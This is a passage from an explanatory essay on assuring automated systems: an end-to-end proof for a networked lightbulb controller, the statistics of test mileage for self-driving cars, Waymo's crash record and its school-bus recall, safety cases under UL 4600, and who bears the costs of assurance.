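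Maria could apply the same idea to her roof payment by asking Harris Building whether it has received $4,800. This would test the agent, the mandate and the bank together, including any link she didn't know about. But she would get the answer only after the money had left her account, and some mistakes, such as a car missing a stop sign, can't be undone at all. A file transfer is also unusually easy to check, because the right result is an exact copy. For many other decisions, somebody has to know what the person wanted and check what happened against it.

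### One proof for a lightbulb

A proof can also cover several links at once. In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) built a networked controller that switches a lightbulb on and off. They proved a single theorem about its program, compiler and processor. It establishes, roughly, that the controller obeys well-formed network commands to switch the bulb and ignores all other data it receives.

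Separate proofs of the three parts could have left a gap between them. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by one of the lightbulb's makers, gives the example of a program that tries to read item 101 from a list of 100. The program's proof might assume that this returns a harmless default value. The compiler's proof might assume that no program does this, and allow the compiler to produce any code for one that does, even code with a safety check missing. Each proof is valid under its own assumptions, but the combined system is unsafe.

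A single proof fails unless the compiler provides exactly what the program's proof relies on. The descriptions of the programming language and the processor's instructions become intermediate steps in the proof, so an auditor doesn't have to trust them. The auditor still has to trust the proof checker, the statement of what the bulb should do, and the description of the language that defines the hardware. Extending the proof to more layers can therefore shrink the trusted base.

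The theorem covers only the digital parts, so it doesn't guarantee that the bulb works. A later project used a cryptographic protocol to let only the owner open a garage door, but its proof covered only the software.

### How many miles are enough?

The alternative is to count failures on the road without examining the links. This checks the whole pipeline, but it takes a long time when failures are rare.

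Let r be the rate of fatalities per mile for human drivers. If a self-driving car has the same rate, its chance of driving m miles without a fatality is about e^(−rm). For 95% confidence that the car's rate is lower than r, this chance must fall to 5%:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single fatality during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it.

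Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to 275 million, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killed someone in one of them, and pushed that car into an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*).

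The national average crash rate isn't a fair comparison for every city. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison, so it relies on less serious crashes.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

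| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. A count of 3 is small, but even allowing for chance at the 95% level, the true average would be below 9.

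Waymo's figures come from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human figures come from police reports. Both count crashes regardless of who caused them. The human figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the last row, Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

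The main comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. This probably works against Waymo, because driving is more dangerous overnight, and the share of miles driven then is four times as high for Waymo as for human drivers. In a separate study, which covered 127 million miles and matched both place and time, Waymo was involved in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

These are the company's own studies, although anyone can check them against the published data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a separate analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. IIHS had to judge from the descriptions which crashes a person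 would have reported, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS considers the federal data too poor to continuously monitor a much larger fleet.

Some critics think the conclusion is still premature. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that even if the cars are safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The human average also includes people who are drunk or tired, so beating it doesn't mean a Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver. A report that circulated in New York claimed that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers, but according to Miller, the crash with the speeding Tesla made up a third of the report's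 statistical case.

The evidence seems strong that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than ordinary traffic in these cities, but it is much weaker for the latest version of the software. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. At Waymo's past crash rates, a month of driving would lead to about 11 injury crashes but only 0.2 serious ones. A new version that doubled the rate of serious crashes could therefore run for many months before anyone could tell from the totals.

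### Waymo and stopped school buses

Crash totals also can't reveal dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a crash. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended the small stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped for these buses but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release from August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past. Each feature makes sense separately, but together they defeated the purpose of stopping for the bus.

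Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September and knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions from the fault.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. Cameras on the buses recorded them. The cameras serve as an end-to-end check because they show what the car did without relying on any part of Waymo's system.

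NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction:

1. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
2. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
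3. The worker answered "No".
4. The Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out.

Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt.

From the kerb, the January incident would have looked just like the autumn ones, with a Waymo stopping for the bus and then driving past it. But in the autumn the program had a bad rule, while in January a remote worker gave it a false answer. The November fix addressed the rule but couldn't make a remote worker answer correctly. Engineers could also fault the program for accepting the answer, since it had already stopped for the bus. Camera footage can show that something in the pipeline failed, but investigators need the car's internal records to find out what.

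In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to the agency. A query is not a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

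It is hard to tell how well the fix worked without the total number of incidents and their dates. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the six months after, most would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 2.5. If the fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen further. Even so, most of the incidents came after an update that Waymo said addressed the problem, so its cars were still passing stopped buses.

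Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an incident leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

The company also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who often break this law. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin. Waymo's 23 are a tiny share of that, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus. It would also have to account for how a bad rule, unlike one careless driver, affects the whole fleet.

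### Assurance cases

Proofs, component tests and road records are different kinds of evidence, and no formula combines them all. An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim about a system. When the claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The main claim is divided into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

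For school buses, the main claim might be that the car stops and stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. Smaller claims would be that the car recognises the signals, that no other rule makes it leave early, and that remote workers answer its questions correctly. To support the last claim, the company could regularly send workers questions with known answers. An assessor who saw no evidence for that claim would know the argument was incomplete.

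UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It lists topics that the argument must cover but sets no minimum number of test miles and no driving test. The company chooses its own argument, and an independent assessor examines it. The company must also take measurements to check its claims once the cars are in service. For example, if the case assumes that fewer than one car in 100,000 passes a stopped bus illegally and the real figure is higher, the company has to revise the argument or the car.

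Waymo says it decides whether software is safe enough before release, using its own approval process and a safety case. It treats its crash record as a check after release. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes a further assessment of how credible the safety case's argument and evidence are.

Critics doubt that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look hard enough for reasons it isn't. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson (2011) warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. She wants engineers to start by looking for ways the system could cause harm.

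The loss of a British military aircraft gives some support to this worry. The aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

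UL 4600's list of topics makes it harder to overlook a whole subject, and an independent assessor helps if that person is free to reject the safety case. But an assessor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to approve it. The company could reduce this problem by paying a separate team to look for faults in the safety case and publishing what they find. Even then, a safety case can't guarantee that its list of dangers is complete, a weakness it shares with the sum of four failure rates.

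### What assurance costs, and who pays

Assurance costs money even before a system is used. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reported one of the first complete proofs of an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls the rest. Designing and writing the kernel's 8,700 lines of code took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. AI models have since made some proofs very cheap, but somebody still has to write the right specification, guard the data centre and train the remote workers. Some methods also add work to every decision. Succinct proofs, for example, can take over 40 times as much work as running the model.

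Delaying a new system can lead to avoidable deaths if it is safer than the old one. In most of the futures that Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), releasing self-driving cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But nobody knows for sure before release that the cars are even slightly safer, and finding out causes much of the delay.

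The third cost is lost service. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, asks what standard a company should use to decide when to stop operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

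Suspending the service during those hours might have led to about one extra injury crash every two months. This rough estimate assumes that Waymo's cars drive 200,000 miles a month in Austin then, and that every passenger would have travelled the same distance in an ordinary car instead. It uses Waymo's own figures for the city, which are 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.52 for its cars. The extra crashes matter, but they have to be weighed against the chance of hitting a child who has good reason to think the traffic has stopped. Safety drivers could have reduced that risk while keeping the service running, so Waymo's claim to be safer overall doesn't justify its refusal.

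Caution can also harm people who never use the service. Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. A lender that accepts statements only from an approved list of banks protects itself against forgeries, but it may deny a loan to an honest applicant whose small bank isn't on the list.

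The people who decide how much to spend on assurance often aren't the ones harmed when it is inadequate. The Australian government saved itself the work of checking people's fortnightly pay, and Robodebt's victims had to prove that they owed nothing. In Austin, Waymo would have lost fares by suspending its service for a few weeks, but the children bore the risk while it kept running. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the district's tickets were $300 each, so tickets for all 19 violations in that count would have cost the company $5,700, probably much less than a suspension. Larger penalties, or a regulator with the power to suspend the service, would give a company more reason to pay for the checks.
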